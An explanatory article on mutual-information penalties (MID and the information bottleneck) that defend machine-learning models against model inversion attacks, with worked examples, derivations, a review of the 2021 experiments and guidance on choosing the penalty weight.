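# Mutual-information penalties for limiting what a released model's outputs reveal

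## What a released model can reveal, and how mutual information measures it

Outsiders who can query or download a released machine-learning model can learn things its owner meant to keep private, such as what the people in the training data look like. Mutual-information penalties are one family of defences. They add a term to the quantity that training minimises, and this term grows with the statistical dependence between the model's inputs and its outputs or the values in its inner layers. Mutual information, which comes from information theory, the mathematics of uncertainty, measures this dependence in bits.

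Face recognition is the usual example. A face-recognition model takes a photograph and returns a name, often with a confidence score for every name on its list. *Model Inversion Attacks that Exploit Confidence Information and Basic Countermeasures* (Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart, 2015) shows how an attacker with a person's name and access to the model, but no photograph of that person, can reconstruct an image of their face. The attacker searches for the image that gets the highest confidence score for the name, using gradient descent to repeatedly adjust each of roughly ten thousand pixel values in whichever direction raises the score. The resulting face is imperfect, but when the researchers asked workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to pick the person out of a line-up, the workers chose correctly more than 80% of the time for the simplest of the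 three models tested.

Those models were small by later standards. Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2019), in *The Secret Revealer*, extended the attack to deep neural networks. They trained an image generator on public photographs of other people, then searched only among faces the generator could produce, which avoided meaningless patterns of pixels. Attacks still work this way. Smith, Torp and Breuer (2026), in *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff*, give their attacker the model's weights, a large stock of auxiliary data and a generator. They measure attack accuracy as the share of reconstructions that a separate classifier recognises as the targeted person. For an undefended network trained on the FaceScrub face dataset, accuracy was 82% with the field's usual attack and 97% with a better-tuned version.

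### What the owner wants to hide, and from whom

Training data is the most obvious thing to protect, and it doesn't have to be pictures. Fredrikson and other colleagues published the earliest attack of this kind a year before the face experiments. It targeted a model for choosing a starting dose of the drug warfarin. An attacker who knew the dose and the rest of a patient's record could infer the patient's genetic marker.

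Internal activations, the intermediate numbers a network computes on the way from an input to an answer, are also worth hiding. The survey *Deep Learning Model Inversion Attacks and Defenses* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists them, along with parameters and outputs, as material from which an attacker can reconstruct an input. The model's learned knowledge is worth hiding too, because a competitor might copy it. The term "private internals" covers training data, internal activations and learned knowledge. "Leakage" means what an outsider can learn about these from the released model, and "utility" means how well the model does its intended task, usually measured as test accuracy.

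The face attack is a model inversion attack, which tries to reconstruct recognisable examples of a class in the training data. In membership inference, the attacker already has a person's record and wants to know whether the model was trained on it. Model extraction means building a substitute that behaves like the original model. An attacker can also extract a substitute and then invert it, as Trail of Bits' *PrivacyRaven* (2021) did in a proof of concept.

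In *Improving Robustness to Model Inversion Attacks via Mutual Information Regularization*, Wang, Zhang and Jia (2021) point out that inversion can also expose a person without recovering an exact training image, because any recognisable picture of their face is enough. They therefore aim to protect the whole distribution of inputs behind a label. The information measures below likewise treat the input as a random draw from that distribution.

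How much an attacker can do depends on what the owner hands over:

- With hard-label access, the attacker sees only the top label, such as a name.
- With soft-label access, the attacker sees the full output probabilities, one number for every possible label.
- With white-box access, the attacker has the model's weights, and so can run it privately, read its activations for any input and compute exact gradients.

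Other papers use different names for the same categories. *Generative Model Inversion Through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis* (2025) sorts attackers into white-box, black-box and label-only. In *Label-only Model Inversion Attack* (2022), the black-box attacker sees the label and the confidence scores, which is soft-label access. An attack can also combine categories. For example, *On the Relationship between Model Quantization and Model Inversion Attacks* (2026) describes an attack called LOKT that uses hard labels to train surrogate models, then inverts the surrogates with white-box methods.

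### Entropy and Kullback–Leibler divergence

Suppose a face-recognition model only ever receives four photographs, two of Alice and two of Bob, each equally likely. Let X be the photograph and Y the name of the person in it.

Entropy measures how uncertain someone is about X before seeing anything. Scarlett (2025), in *CS5275 Lecture 8*, a set of lecture notes, builds it up from single events. Learning that an event of probability p has happened yields log₂(1/p) bits, so a certain event yields nothing and a fair coin toss yields one bit. Entropy is the average of this over all the values that X can take:

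H(X) = Σₓ p(x) log₂ (1/p(x))

Each photograph has probability 1/4, so H(X) = log₂ 4 = 2 bits. Two yes-or-no questions are enough to identify the photograph, first "Is it Alice?" and then "Is it the first of that person's two photographs?" The name alone has entropy H(Y) = 1 bit.

Conditional entropy is the uncertainty that remains, on average, after one has seen something else:

H(X|Y) = Σ_y p(y) H(X|Y=y)

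If someone knows that the picture shows Alice, two equally likely candidates remain. The same is true for Bob, so H(X|Y) = 1 bit. Extra knowledge cannot raise entropy on average, though a particular observation can leave someone less sure than before.

Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, compares two probability distributions P and Q over the same outcomes:

D(P‖Q) = Σₓ P(x) log₂ (P(x)/Q(x))

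Scarlett explains the KL divergence D(P‖Q) through data compression. If data follow P but are compressed with a code designed for Q, D(P‖Q) is the average number of extra bits the code uses per symbol, compared with a code designed for P. It is never negative, and it is zero only when P and Q are identical.

The KL divergence D(P‖Q) depends on the order of P and Q, so it is not a distance in the ordinary sense. Suppose P puts all its probability on Alice and Q splits it evenly between Alice and Bob. Then D(P‖Q) is 1 bit, but D(Q‖P) is infinite, because Bob has positive probability under Q and zero probability under P.

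### Mutual information

The mutual information between two quantities A and B is the drop in uncertainty about A that comes from seeing B:

I(A;B) = H(A) − H(A|B)

Mutual information is therefore the average number of bits you learn about A by observing B. It is symmetric, so you learn as much about B, on average, by observing A. It is zero if and only if A and B are independent, and it never exceeds the entropy of either one. For the photographs, I(X;Y) = 2 − 1 = 1 bit, because knowing the name answers one of the two yes-or-no questions.

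KL divergence gives the same number by another route. Let P(A,B) be the joint distribution of the pair, and let P(A)P(B) be the distribution the pair would have if A and B were independent. Then

I(A;B) = D( P(A,B) ‖ P(A)P(B) ) = Σₐ p(a) D( P(B|A=a) ‖ P(B) )

The last expression is the most relevant for neural networks. For each input a, it measures how much the distribution of outputs for that input differs from the overall distribution of outputs, then averages over inputs. If the model's output distribution is the same for every input, every term is zero.

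Conditional mutual information asks the same question of someone who already knows a further quantity C:

I(A;B|C) = H(A|C) − H(A|B,C)

Conditional mutual information is the average number of bits you learn about A from B when you already know C. It matters for released models because the owner often intends to reveal the label, as with a face-recognition model that is supposed to reveal the name. When C is the label Y, conditional mutual information measures how much the output reveals about the photograph beyond the name.

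### The chain from label to output

Four variables describe what happens when a model answers a query, and they form a chain:

Y → X → Z → Ŷ

In the Markov chain Y → X → Z → Ŷ, Y is the true label, X the input, Z an internal state (the activations at some layer) and Ŷ a label drawn from the model's output probabilities. Y comes first because the label affects the input, as a person's identity affects how their photograph looks. Each variable depends on the earlier ones only through the one immediately before it, since the network computes Z using only X and produces Ŷ using only Z.

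The data-processing inequality says that later steps in the chain cannot hold more information about X than earlier ones:

I(X;Ŷ) ≤ I(X;Z)

The proof starts from the definition I(X;Ŷ) = H(X) − H(X|Ŷ). Observing Z as well as Ŷ cannot increase the uncertainty about X, so I(X;Ŷ) is at most H(X) − H(X|Z,Ŷ). Ŷ depends on X only through Z, so once Z is known, Ŷ adds no information about X, and H(X|Z,Ŷ) = H(X|Z). The upper bound is therefore H(X) − H(X|Z), which is I(X;Z).

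The data processing inequality is useful to a defender because any upper bound on the information in an internal state also applies to every output computed from that state.

Because the output Ŷ depends on the name Y only through the photograph X, the data-processing inequality also gives I(Y;Ŷ) ≤ I(X;Ŷ). The output therefore carries at least as much information about the photograph as about the name.

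A second identity splits the information Z holds about the input X into two parts. The chain rule for mutual information expands the information Z holds about X and the label Y together in either order, so I(X;Z) + I(Y;Z|X) = I(Y;Z) + I(X;Z|Y).

Once X is known, Z holds nothing further about Y, so I(Y;Z|X) = 0. This leaves

I(X;Z) = I(Y;Z) + I(X;Z|Y)

The part I(Y;Z) is information about the label, and utility depends on this part. The remainder, I(X;Z|Y), is information about the input that the label does not account for. The same split holds if Ŷ or any other output of the model replaces Z.

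### Four photographs, three models

Three models receive the four photographs. The first releases the exact photograph, the second releases only the name, and the third releases the same constant for every photograph.

Before seeing any output, an outsider has 2 bits of uncertainty about X. Seeing the exact photograph removes both bits. Seeing the name leaves two candidates, or 1 bit of uncertainty, so it removes 1 bit. Seeing the constant removes none.

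Next, suppose the outsider knows the name from the start, so only H(X|Y) = 1 bit of uncertainty remains. The exact photograph removes that bit, because it shows which of Alice's two pictures went in. The name removes none of it, because the outsider already knows the name, and the constant removes none either.

| The model releases | I(X;output) | I(Y;output) | I(X;output\|Y) |
|---|---|---|---|
| the exact photograph | 2 bits | 1 bit | 1 bit |
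| only the name | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| a constant | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |

In every row, the first number is the sum of the other two, as the split requires. The model that releases the name is as good at recognition as the one that releases the photograph, but reveals one bit less.

The output an observer sees depends on their level of access. For example, if a model assigns Alice probabilities of 0.95 and 0.85 for her two photographs, and 0.05 and 0.15 for Bob's two, its top label is always the right name, so a hard-label observer gets 1 bit about X per query. A soft-label observer who knows these figures gets 2 bits, because each photograph produces different probabilities and can be identified from them. Ŷ, a single label drawn at random from those probabilities, carries only about 0.55 bits, since the draw is sometimes wrong. The probabilities sit between Z and Ŷ in the chain,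 so by the data-processing inequality, I(X;Ŷ) ≤ I(X;probabilities) ≤ I(X;Z).

### Dependence as a cost

Ordinary training adjusts a model f to make its average prediction error, the loss, as small as possible. If dependence between input and output is what an attacker exploits, then the owner can charge the model for it during training:

minimise E[ loss(Y, f(X)) ] + λ · I(X;Ŷ)

E denotes the average over the data, and λ is the weight on the leakage term. Wang and colleagues built the first defence on this objective. They note that if a classifier's output were independent of its input, an attacker could learn nothing from it about the inputs behind a label, but the classifier would be useless. This is the constant in the last row of the table. The leakage term pushes the model towards that outcome and the loss term pushes against it, so a larger λ reduces the dependence between input and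 output but makes the model less useful. The leakage term can also be replaced with a different one. An owner can penalise I(X;Z), which by the data-processing inequality also limits I(X;Ŷ), or penalise only I(X;Z|Y), which leaves information about the label unpenalised.

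## Penalising the information that outputs carry about inputs

Wang and colleagues published the defence that penalises I(X;Ŷ), called Mutual Information Regularization based Defense (MID), at the AAAI conference in 2021. Existing defences either worked for only one kind of model or used differentially private training, which adds enough randomness that the finished model depends only slightly on any one record. Fredrikson and colleagues had already found, with the warfarin model, that differential privacy blocked inversion only when the noise was large enough to make the model much worse at dosing. Wang and colleagues wanted one principle that would apply to many kinds of model and reduce accuracy less.

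### How the penalty changes a model's outputs

Mutual information is symmetric, so I(X;Ŷ) also equals the drop in uncertainty about the output that comes from seeing the input:

I(X;Ŷ) = H(Ŷ) − H(Ŷ|X)

Substituting this into the training objective gives

minimise E[ loss(Y, f(X)) ] + λ·H(Ŷ) − λ·H(Ŷ|X)

Wang and colleagues write Ŷ for the model's output, which may be a predicted dose, a class or a set of confidence scores. Elsewhere Ŷ is a single label drawn from those scores. The difference doesn't matter for neural networks, because the bound Wang and colleagues use covers both.

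Training can shrink the penalty by lowering H(Ŷ), so that different inputs get the same or similar outputs, or by raising H(Ŷ|X), so that the same input gets different outputs on different runs. Raising H(Ŷ|X) requires a model with randomness in its computation. In a deterministic model the input fixes the output, so H(Ŷ|X) is zero and the penalty reduces to H(Ŷ).

The four photographs of Alice and Bob show what each change costs:

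| The model returns | H(Ŷ) | H(Ŷ\|X) | I(X;Ŷ) | Wrong names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the right name every time | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit | 0% |
| "Alice" for three of the four photographs | 0.81 bits | 0 bits | 0.81 bits | 25% |
| the right name with probability 0.9, otherwise the wrong one | 1 bit | 0.47 bits | 0.53 bits | 10% |

Both altered models reveal less and make more mistakes. The model that is always right reveals nothing beyond the name, yet the penalty still counts a full bit for it. Peng, Lan and colleagues (2022), in *Bilateral Dependency Optimization*, object to MID because the task loss encourages dependence between inputs and outputs while the penalty discourages it.

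Wang and colleagues illustrate both effects with a stochastic face-recognition network trained on the FaceScrub dataset. Training with the penalty made the confidence scores for all the test photographs of one person cluster more tightly. When they passed a single photograph through the network many times, its confidence score varied more as λ increased. These plots cover only one person and one photograph, so they don't measure how strong the effects are in general.

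Computing I(X;Ŷ) exactly would require the joint distribution of inputs and outputs, which nobody has for real data such as photographs. Wang and colleagues therefore derived a separate approximation for each kind of model that earlier inversion attacks had succeeded against.

### Linear regression

A linear regression returns ŷ = Ax, where x is a person's record and A holds the fitted weights. It is deterministic, so only the entropy of the predictions matters. To estimate that entropy, Wang and colleagues place a bell curve of width σ on the prediction for each of the N training records and average the curves:

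p(ŷ) = (1/N) Σᵢ 𝒩(ŷ; Axᵢ, σ²)

Here 𝒩(ŷ; m, σ²) is the Gaussian density with mean m and variance σ². An average of bell curves like this is a Gaussian mixture, and its entropy has no exact formula. Wang and colleagues borrow an approximation based on a Taylor expansion, which replaces the average over each bell curve with the value at its centre:

penalty = −(1/N) Σᵢ log [ (1/N) Σⱼ 𝒩(Axᵢ; Axⱼ, σ²) ]

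For record i, the inner sum is large when many other records have predictions within about σ of Axᵢ, so the penalty is small when predictions are crowded. The penalty is lowest when all N predictions coincide and log N higher when they all lie many σ apart. Training with this term pulls the predicted doses together, so any one dose is compatible with more combinations of genetic markers.

The width σ is a free parameter that sets how close two predictions must be to count as the same. The penalty would be useless without it, because almost any choice of A gives different records at least slightly different predictions, and N distinct, equally likely predictions have entropy log N whatever A is.

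### Decision trees

A decision tree sorts a record by a series of questions about its features, then returns the most common class among the training records that ended up in the same place. Wang and colleagues altered ID3, a classic algorithm that Quinlan published in 1986 for growing such trees. At each step, ID3 scores every unused feature by how well it separates the classes, splits the data on the best one, and repeats the process on each part. If C(F) is the usual score for feature F, MID instead picks the feature with the highest value of

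C(F) − λ·H(Ŷ)

They estimate H(Ŷ) from the training set.

For example, suppose that three of ten training records are labelled "yes" and seven "no", and that the tree is limited to one split. Feature F splits the records into two groups of five, with all three "yes" records in one group, so the tree returns "yes" for five records and "no" for five. Feature G separates one "yes" record from the other nine, so the tree returns "yes" once and "no" nine times.

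| Feature | C, in bits gained | H(Ŷ) | C − λ·H(Ŷ) at λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| F | 0.40 | 1 | −0.10 |
| G | 0.19 | 0.47 | −0.04 |

Ordinary ID3 chooses F, and MID with λ = 0.5 chooses G. Both trees misclassify two records out of ten, but the tree built on G gives the same answer for nearly every record, so its output reveals less about the input record.

### Neural networks: why the network needs noise

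For a neural network, Wang and colleagues penalise I(X;Z), which the data-processing inequality makes an upper bound on I(X;Ŷ). They also express the task loss in terms of information, which gives

minimise −I(Z;Y) + λ·I(Z;X)

This objective is the information bottleneck, which Tishby and colleagues proposed in 1999. It keeps Z's information about the label and discards its other information about the input.

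Gradient descent cannot optimise this objective in an ordinary network, because changing the weights does not change its value. *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) covers deterministic networks whose activation functions are strictly increasing, such as tanh or the sigmoid. Over a finite dataset, I(X;Z) in such a network equals H(X), the entropy of the data, whatever the weights are. If the dataset has 10,000 different photographs, the activations identify each one exactly, so I(X;Z) stays at log₂ 10,000, or about 13.3 bits, throughout training.

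Amjad and Geiger (2018), in *Learning Representations for Neural Network-Based Classification Using the Information Bottleneck Principle*, prove that when inputs vary continuously, I(X;Z) is infinite for almost every choice of weights in deterministic networks with common activation functions, including tanh, the sigmoid and leaky ReLU. In the other deterministic cases they analyse, the objective is piecewise constant, so its slope is zero nearly everywhere.

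Adding random noise to Z removes the problem. Two photographs whose activations differ by much less than the noise become hard to tell apart using Z, so I(X;Z) is finite and changes smoothly as the weights move activations closer together or further apart.

### Neural networks: the variational bound

Noise makes I(X;Z) finite but still too hard to compute. Wang and colleagues therefore use a variational bound, a computable quantity that always lies on one side of the true value. They take it from *Deep Variational Information Bottleneck* by Alemi, Fischer and colleagues (2016), who wanted networks that generalise better and resist deliberately altered inputs, and were not concerned with privacy. Alemi and colleagues write β for the weight λ.

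The noisy part of the network is an encoder. For each input x it outputs a list of means μ(x) and a list of standard deviations σ(x), and it draws each coordinate of Z from a Gaussian with that mean and standard deviation. The distribution of Z for a given input, p(z|x), is therefore known exactly. (This σ(x) is a learned output, unlike the fixed σ in the linear regression.)

By the definition of mutual information as an average KL divergence,

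I(X;Z) = Eₓ[ D( p(z|x) ‖ p(z) ) ]

The difficulty is p(z), the distribution of Z over all possible inputs. Computing it means averaging the encoder over every photograph that the model could receive. Alemi and colleagues replace it with a fixed distribution r(z), called the prior, which they choose in advance. To see what this does, split the logarithm inside the divergence:

log [ p(z|x)/r(z) ] = log [ p(z|x)/p(z) ] + log [ p(z)/r(z) ]

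Averaging both sides over inputs and over draws of Z gives

Eₓ[ D( p(z|x) ‖ r(z) ) ] = I(X;Z) + D( p(z) ‖ r(z) )

KL divergence is never negative, so the left-hand side is an upper bound on I(X;Z). The bound contains only known quantities and exceeds I(X;Z) by exactly D(p(z)‖r(z)), the mismatch between the prior and the real distribution of Z.

Alemi and colleagues use a standard Gaussian as the prior, with mean 0 and variance 1 in every coordinate. The divergence for one input then has a simple formula, with natural logarithms and a sum over the coordinates k of Z:

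D = ½ Σₖ ( μₖ² + σₖ² − 1 − ln σₖ² )

This gives the divergence in nats, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. The divergence is zero when μ = 0 and σ = 1 for every coordinate, because the encoder's output then has the same noise distribution for every input. A coordinate with μ = 2 and σ = 0.5 contributes about 3.3 bits.

The formula has the two effects on outputs that Wang and colleagues describe. The term μₖ² pulls the means for all inputs towards zero, and so towards each other. The terms in σₖ penalise small standard deviations, which keeps Z noisy for any given input.

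The term −I(Z;Y) needs a bound as well. The rest of the network, after Z, turns z into a probability q(y|z) for each label. The usual classification loss, cross-entropy, is the average of −log q(y|z) for the correct label, and it satisfies

E[ −log q(y|z) ] = H(Y|Z) + E[ D( p(y|z) ‖ q(y|z) ) ] ≥ H(Y|Z)

Since I(Z;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|Z), the cross-entropy minus H(Y) is an upper bound on −I(Z;Y). H(Y) depends only on the data, so training can ignore it. What remains is ordinary classification training with one extra term for each example:

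minimise (1/N) Σₙ { E[ −ln q(yₙ|z) ] + λ · D( p(z|xₙ) ‖ r(z) ) }

For each training image, the computation runs as follows:

1. The network computes μ(x) and σ(x).
2. It draws ε from a standard Gaussian and sets z = μ(x) + σ(x)·ε.
3. The final layers turn z into label probabilities, which give the cross-entropy.
4. The formula for D gives the leakage term, with no sampling.

This way of writing z, called the reparameterisation trick, puts all the randomness in ε, which doesn't depend on the weights. Gradients can therefore pass through μ and σ, and one draw per image gives an unbiased estimate of the gradient.

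Later implementations add the noise near the end of the network. *Rank Matters* (2024) describes sampling at the penultimate layer, and *MIBench* (2024), a benchmark of inversion attacks and defences, describes MID as a Gaussian perturbation of the features just before the classification head. Penalising a late layer does not limit how much information the earlier layers carry about the image.

Before multiplication by λ, the penalty is an upper bound on I(X;Z), but it can be loose. For example, an encoder that maps every photograph to μ = 2 and σ = 1 reveals nothing, yet its penalty is 2 nats (2.9 bits) per coordinate. Training can then reduce the penalty by shifting all the means to zero without hiding anything more. Peng and colleagues criticise MID for optimising only an approximation of the mutual information. Amjad and Geiger attribute the successes of bottleneck training to the changes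 that make it workable, such as adding noise and replacing the objective with a better-behaved one, and not to the information bottleneck principle.

The guarantee also covers only what the network computes from the noisy Z. An attacker with white-box access can read μ(x) without the noise, and the bound does not limit how much μ(x) reveals.

### The 2021 experiments

Wang and colleagues tested MID against the strongest inversion attacks published at the time. They define a black-box attacker as one who can only query the model.

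| Attack | Access | Model | Data | Competing defences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive MAP | black-box | linear regression | warfarin dosing records | differential privacy |
| Naive MAP | black-box | decision tree | FiveThirtyEight survey | differential privacy, Priority |
| Knowledge Alignment | black-box | neural network | FaceScrub faces | differential privacy |
| Update-Leaks | black-box | neural network | CIFAR-10 images | differential privacy |
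| MAP with counts | white-box | decision tree | FiveThirtyEight survey | differential privacy, Priority |
| Generative model inversion | white-box | neural network | CelebA faces | differential privacy |

The MAP (maximum a posteriori) attacks pick the most probable value of a sensitive attribute, given the model's output and whatever else the attacker knows about the person. The version "with counts" also uses the number of training records that followed each path through the tree. In Knowledge Alignment, the attacker trains a second network on similar data to reconstruct inputs from the target model's outputs. Update-Leaks also trains a network to reconstruct data, but it targets a model that its owner keeps updating and uses the difference between the outputs before and after an update. Generative model inversion is the face attack by Zhang and colleagues that uses a generator.

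Every defence has a setting that trades privacy against utility. For MID it is λ, and for differential privacy it is the privacy budget ε, where a smaller budget means more noise. For Priority, which Fredrikson and colleagues designed for decision trees, it is the depth at which the tree uses the sensitive features. Wang and colleagues varied each setting and plotted a curve of the attacker's success against the model's utility for each defence. This is fairer than comparing single settings, because any defence can reduce the attacker's success by making the model useless. They averaged each point over 100 models for regression and trees, and over three for neural networks.

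MID had a better curve than differential privacy against all the attacks. For the face networks, the comparison also included reconstructed images from two models with nearly equal test accuracy, 80.8% for MID and 81.4% for differentially private training. The reconstructions from the differentially private model kept many of the target's facial features, while those from the MID model looked almost entirely like someone else. The differentially private model's extra 0.6 points of accuracy may have helped the attacker slightly, but the difference is too small to explain the gap. Still, a handful of images judged by eye is weaker evidence than the full curves.

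Differential privacy is also a weak alternative for this task. Wang and colleagues note that it is meant to protect the training data, not the whole distribution, and they prove a theorem explaining why it fails against worst-case attacks unless ε is so small that the model is no longer useful. They also tried two simpler defences for black-box access, rounding the confidence scores and adding uniform noise to them, but neither worked at any level of rounding or noise.

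#### Calibration

An owner could defeat some black-box attacks by releasing only the top label. Test accuracy would stay the same, but users would lose the confidence scores. Wang and colleagues therefore also measured how reliable the scores remained, using expected calibration error. This measure sorts predictions into bins by confidence, takes the gap in each bin between the average confidence and the share of correct predictions, and averages the gaps, giving larger bins more weight. If a model is 90% confident in 100 predictions and gets 70 right, that bin has a gap of 20 points. In the Knowledge Alignment and Update-Leaks tests, MID mostly had a much lower calibration error than differential privacy at the same level of robustness.

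#### Who the attacks expose

Attacks worked about equally well on people in the training data and people in the test data. Wang and colleagues conclude that inversion threatens everyone in the population the data came from, and that leaving a person's record out of training does little to protect them. In some earlier studies, attacks worked much better on training data. Wang and colleagues conjecture that the models in those studies had overfitted, partly memorising their training examples, whereas MID and differential privacy both reduce overfitting.

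#### Accuracy and leakage

In every experiment and with every defence, the more accurate models were easier to attack. MID lowered the attacker's success at any given accuracy but did not remove this pattern. An owner who makes a model more accurate can therefore expect to need a stronger defence to keep leakage at the same level.

#### Where MID lost

Priority beat MID on the survey trees when the model's F1 score, a measure of accuracy for unbalanced classes, was above 0.57. This range matters most to owners, who usually want their most accurate model. Model-specific defences also occasionally beat MID in the white-box tests. Wang and colleagues still prefer MID because Priority works only on decision trees and protects only the features that the owner marks as sensitive. An attacker might infer a protected feature from unprotected ones that correlate with it, such as a genetic marker from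 a person's ancestry.

Wang and colleagues write that MID "does not prevent the attack" and only offers a better trade-off between privacy and utility. Stronger attacks in *Rank Matters* have since achieved success rates above 99% against some MID-trained face networks, and *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) disputes that lower dependence protects training data at all. For future work, Wang and colleagues propose borrowing from cryptography and assuming an attacker with limited computing time. Mutual information makes no such assumption, so it measures all the information that an output carries about an input, including information that no real attacker could extract.

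## The weight on the penalty and its two extremes

MID leaves the owner one number to choose: λ, the weight on the leakage term. It works as a price. For neural networks, minimising the MID loss amounts to maximising a score:

score = I(Y;Z) − λ·I(X;Z)

An owner who sets λ = 0.5 is willing to lose up to half a bit of information about the label to remove one bit about the input.

### From no protection to a useless model

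When the owner sets λ = 0, the score rewards information about the label and does not penalize anything else the model keeps about the input. For the four photographs of Alice and Bob, a model that releases the exact photograph and a model that releases only the name both score 1 bit, so training does not favor the more private one.

The other extreme is a model that returns a constant, which scores zero for every λ. By the data-processing inequality, I(Y;Z) is at most I(X;Z), so when λ exceeds 1, every model that reveals something about its input scores below zero. The constant model is then optimal, and I(X;Ŷ) = 0.

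At this extreme, the encoder in a MID network has a penalty of zero for every photograph. The layers after the noise can then do no better than predict each name at its overall frequency, so a model covering 1,000 equally common people would be right once in 1,000 tries.

The weight applies to everything Z holds about the input, which helps when the owner doesn't know what the attacker wants. In *Variational Leakage*, Atashin, Razeghi and colleagues (2021) give the example of an owner who tries to hide gender while the attacker wants a person's identity or facial expression. If S is any attribute that reaches Z only through the input, then I(S;Z) ≤ I(X;Z), so reducing I(X;Z) lowers the upper bound on what Z can reveal about every such attribute. It also lowers the upper bound for the label, which is why the useful range of λ stops at 1.

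### The four photographs: λ as a switch

The scores of the three models for the four photographs are simple functions of λ:

| The model releases | I(Y;Z) | I(X;Z) | Score | Score at λ = 0.5 | Score at λ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the exact photograph | 1 bit | 2 bits | 1 − 2λ | 0 | −2 |
| only the name | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 − λ | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| a constant | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Releasing the name is best for every λ between 0 and 1, and releasing the constant is best for every λ above 1. An owner who raises λ from 0.1 to 0.9 therefore gets the same model, but raising it slightly further, past 1, gives a model that produces the same output for every input.

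### A weight and a cap

An owner could instead set a hard cap, allowing at most r bits of leakage and asking for the most useful model within that limit:

F(r) = the largest I(Y;Z) among models with I(X;Z) ≤ r

Plotting F(r) against r gives the trade-off curve. In *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning*, Goldfeld and Polyanskiy (2020) instead minimize I(X;Z) subject to a lower bound on I(Y;Z), which gives the same curve with the axes swapped.

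The weighted score picks a point on the curve as well. Maximising I(Y;Z) − λ·I(X;Z) means finding the r that maximises F(r) − λr, and at that r the slope of the curve equals λ:

F′(r) = λ

A cap therefore selects a point on the curve by its position, while a weight selects one by its slope. If the curve keeps getting flatter as r grows, each slope occurs at only one point, so every cap has a weight that selects the same point and the two methods are interchangeable. They differ when part of the curve is straight or gets steeper as r grows.

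### A noisy bit

The next example has a curve that bends. Let X be a fair coin toss, recorded as 0 or 1. Y is a copy of X that flips with probability 0.1, so even someone who knows X can't be sure of Y. The owner releases Z, another copy of X, and chooses the probability q that it flips.

Z and Y disagree when exactly one of them has flipped, which happens with probability

p = 0.9q + 0.1(1 − q) = 0.1 + 0.8q

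Write h(p) for the entropy of a coin that comes up heads with probability p. Then I(X;Z) = 1 − h(q) and I(Y;Z) = 1 − h(p). Raising q lowers both, and dividing the two rates of decrease gives the slope of the curve, which is the weight that makes a given q optimal:

λ = 0.8 · log₂((1−p)/p) / log₂((1−q)/q)

| Flip probability q | Leakage I(X;Z) | Information about the label I(Y;Z) | Optimal at λ of about |
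|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (full release) | 1 bit | 0.531 bits | 0 |
| 0.01 | 0.919 bits | 0.506 bits | 0.37 |
| 0.05 | 0.714 bits | 0.416 bits | 0.49 |
| 0.11 | 0.500 bits | 0.303 bits | 0.56 |
| 0.25 | 0.189 bits | 0.119 bits | 0.62 |
| 0.5 (independent) | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0.64 and above |

Full release keeps 0.531 bits of information about the label. Flipping X with probability 0.11 halves the leakage and keeps about 0.303 bits, or 57% of that information. Removing the first half-bit of leakage loses 0.228 bits about the label and removing the remaining half-bit loses 0.303, so equal reductions in leakage lose more label information as the leakage falls. By Mrs Gerber's lemma, no other way of randomising X keeps more information about the label at the same leakage.

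The output collapses to independence at λ = 0.64, well below 1. Near independence, each bit of leakage carries only (1 − 2 × 0.1)² = 0.64 bits about the label, so at that weight the penalty cancels the gain and no release is worth making. The last half-bit of leakage disappears between weights of 0.56 and 0.64, so an owner who overshoots slightly in that range ends up with a useless model.

### Converting between λ and β

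Papers on the information bottleneck usually write T for the internal state and β for the weight, but they don't all attach β to the same term. Alemi and colleagues put it on the leakage term, as do Atashin and colleagues, so their β is λ. Goldfeld and Polyanskiy minimise I(X;T) − β·I(T;Y), where β multiplies the usefulness term. Dividing their objective by β leaves (1/β)·I(X;T) − I(T;Y), so

λ = 1/β

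In this convention a small β means strong compression, whereas a small λ means weak compression. The noisy bit reaches half leakage at β ≈ 1.79 and collapses to zero leakage at β ≈ 1.56 or below.

### When the input fully determines the label

The four photographs and the noisy bit behave differently because a photograph of Alice is always labelled Alice, while the noisy bit leaves some doubt about its label. *Caveats for Information Bottleneck in Deterministic Scenarios* (Kolchinsky, Tracey and Van Kuyk, 2018) shows that when the input X fully determines the label Y, varying λ does not trace the trade-off curve.

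Making the noisy bit less noisy shows why. When Y flips with probability 0.1, the part of the curve from 0.9 bits of leakage down to none corresponds to weights from 0.39 to 0.64. When Y flips with probability 0.01, the same part corresponds only to weights from 0.85 to 0.96. With no flips, each bit of leakage gives one bit of information about the label, so the curve is a straight line of slope 1 and the entire part corresponds to the single weight λ = 1.

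The general curve for a fully determined label has two straight pieces. It rises with slope 1 until leakage reaches H(Y), the entropy of the label, and is flat after that, since nothing can say more about the label than the label itself. The proof that λ cannot explore this curve takes one line:

I(Y;Z) − λ·I(X;Z) ≤ (1 − λ)·I(Y;Z) ≤ (1 − λ)·H(Y)

The left-hand inequality is the data-processing inequality, and the right-hand one holds because I(Y;Z) cannot exceed H(Y). Releasing exactly the label achieves equality in both, so it is optimal for every λ between 0 and 1. At λ = 1 every point on the rising piece is equally good, and at λ = 0 every point on the flat piece is. This matters for real models because most classification datasets give each image one label. Kolchinsky and colleagues note that a training set in which each input occurs only once is enough to cause the problem.

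A cap on leakage lets the owner choose a point between the two extremes. Suppose the owner of the photograph model will accept half a bit of leakage. The model can return the right name with probability 0.5 and a blank otherwise, which leaks half a bit and keeps half a bit of information about the name. No weight singles out this model, because at λ = 1 it only ties with all the other models on the line.

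The half-blank model also illustrates a second caveat. A model can reach any point on the rising piece of the curve by returning the label some of the time and nothing the rest of the time. A model that discards its input at random in this way scores just as well as one that merges similar classes, such as border collies and golden retrievers, and keeps teapots apart from both. A good position on the curve therefore does not mean that the model has discarded anything in particular.

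The third caveat concerns the layers of a network that makes no errors. The last hidden layer must contain all H(Y) bits of information about the label, and by the data-processing inequality, so must every earlier layer. The layers can therefore differ in how much information they contain about the input, but not about the label. If such a network distinguishes 1,000 equally common people, every layer leaks at least log₂ 1,000, or about 10, bits per photograph.

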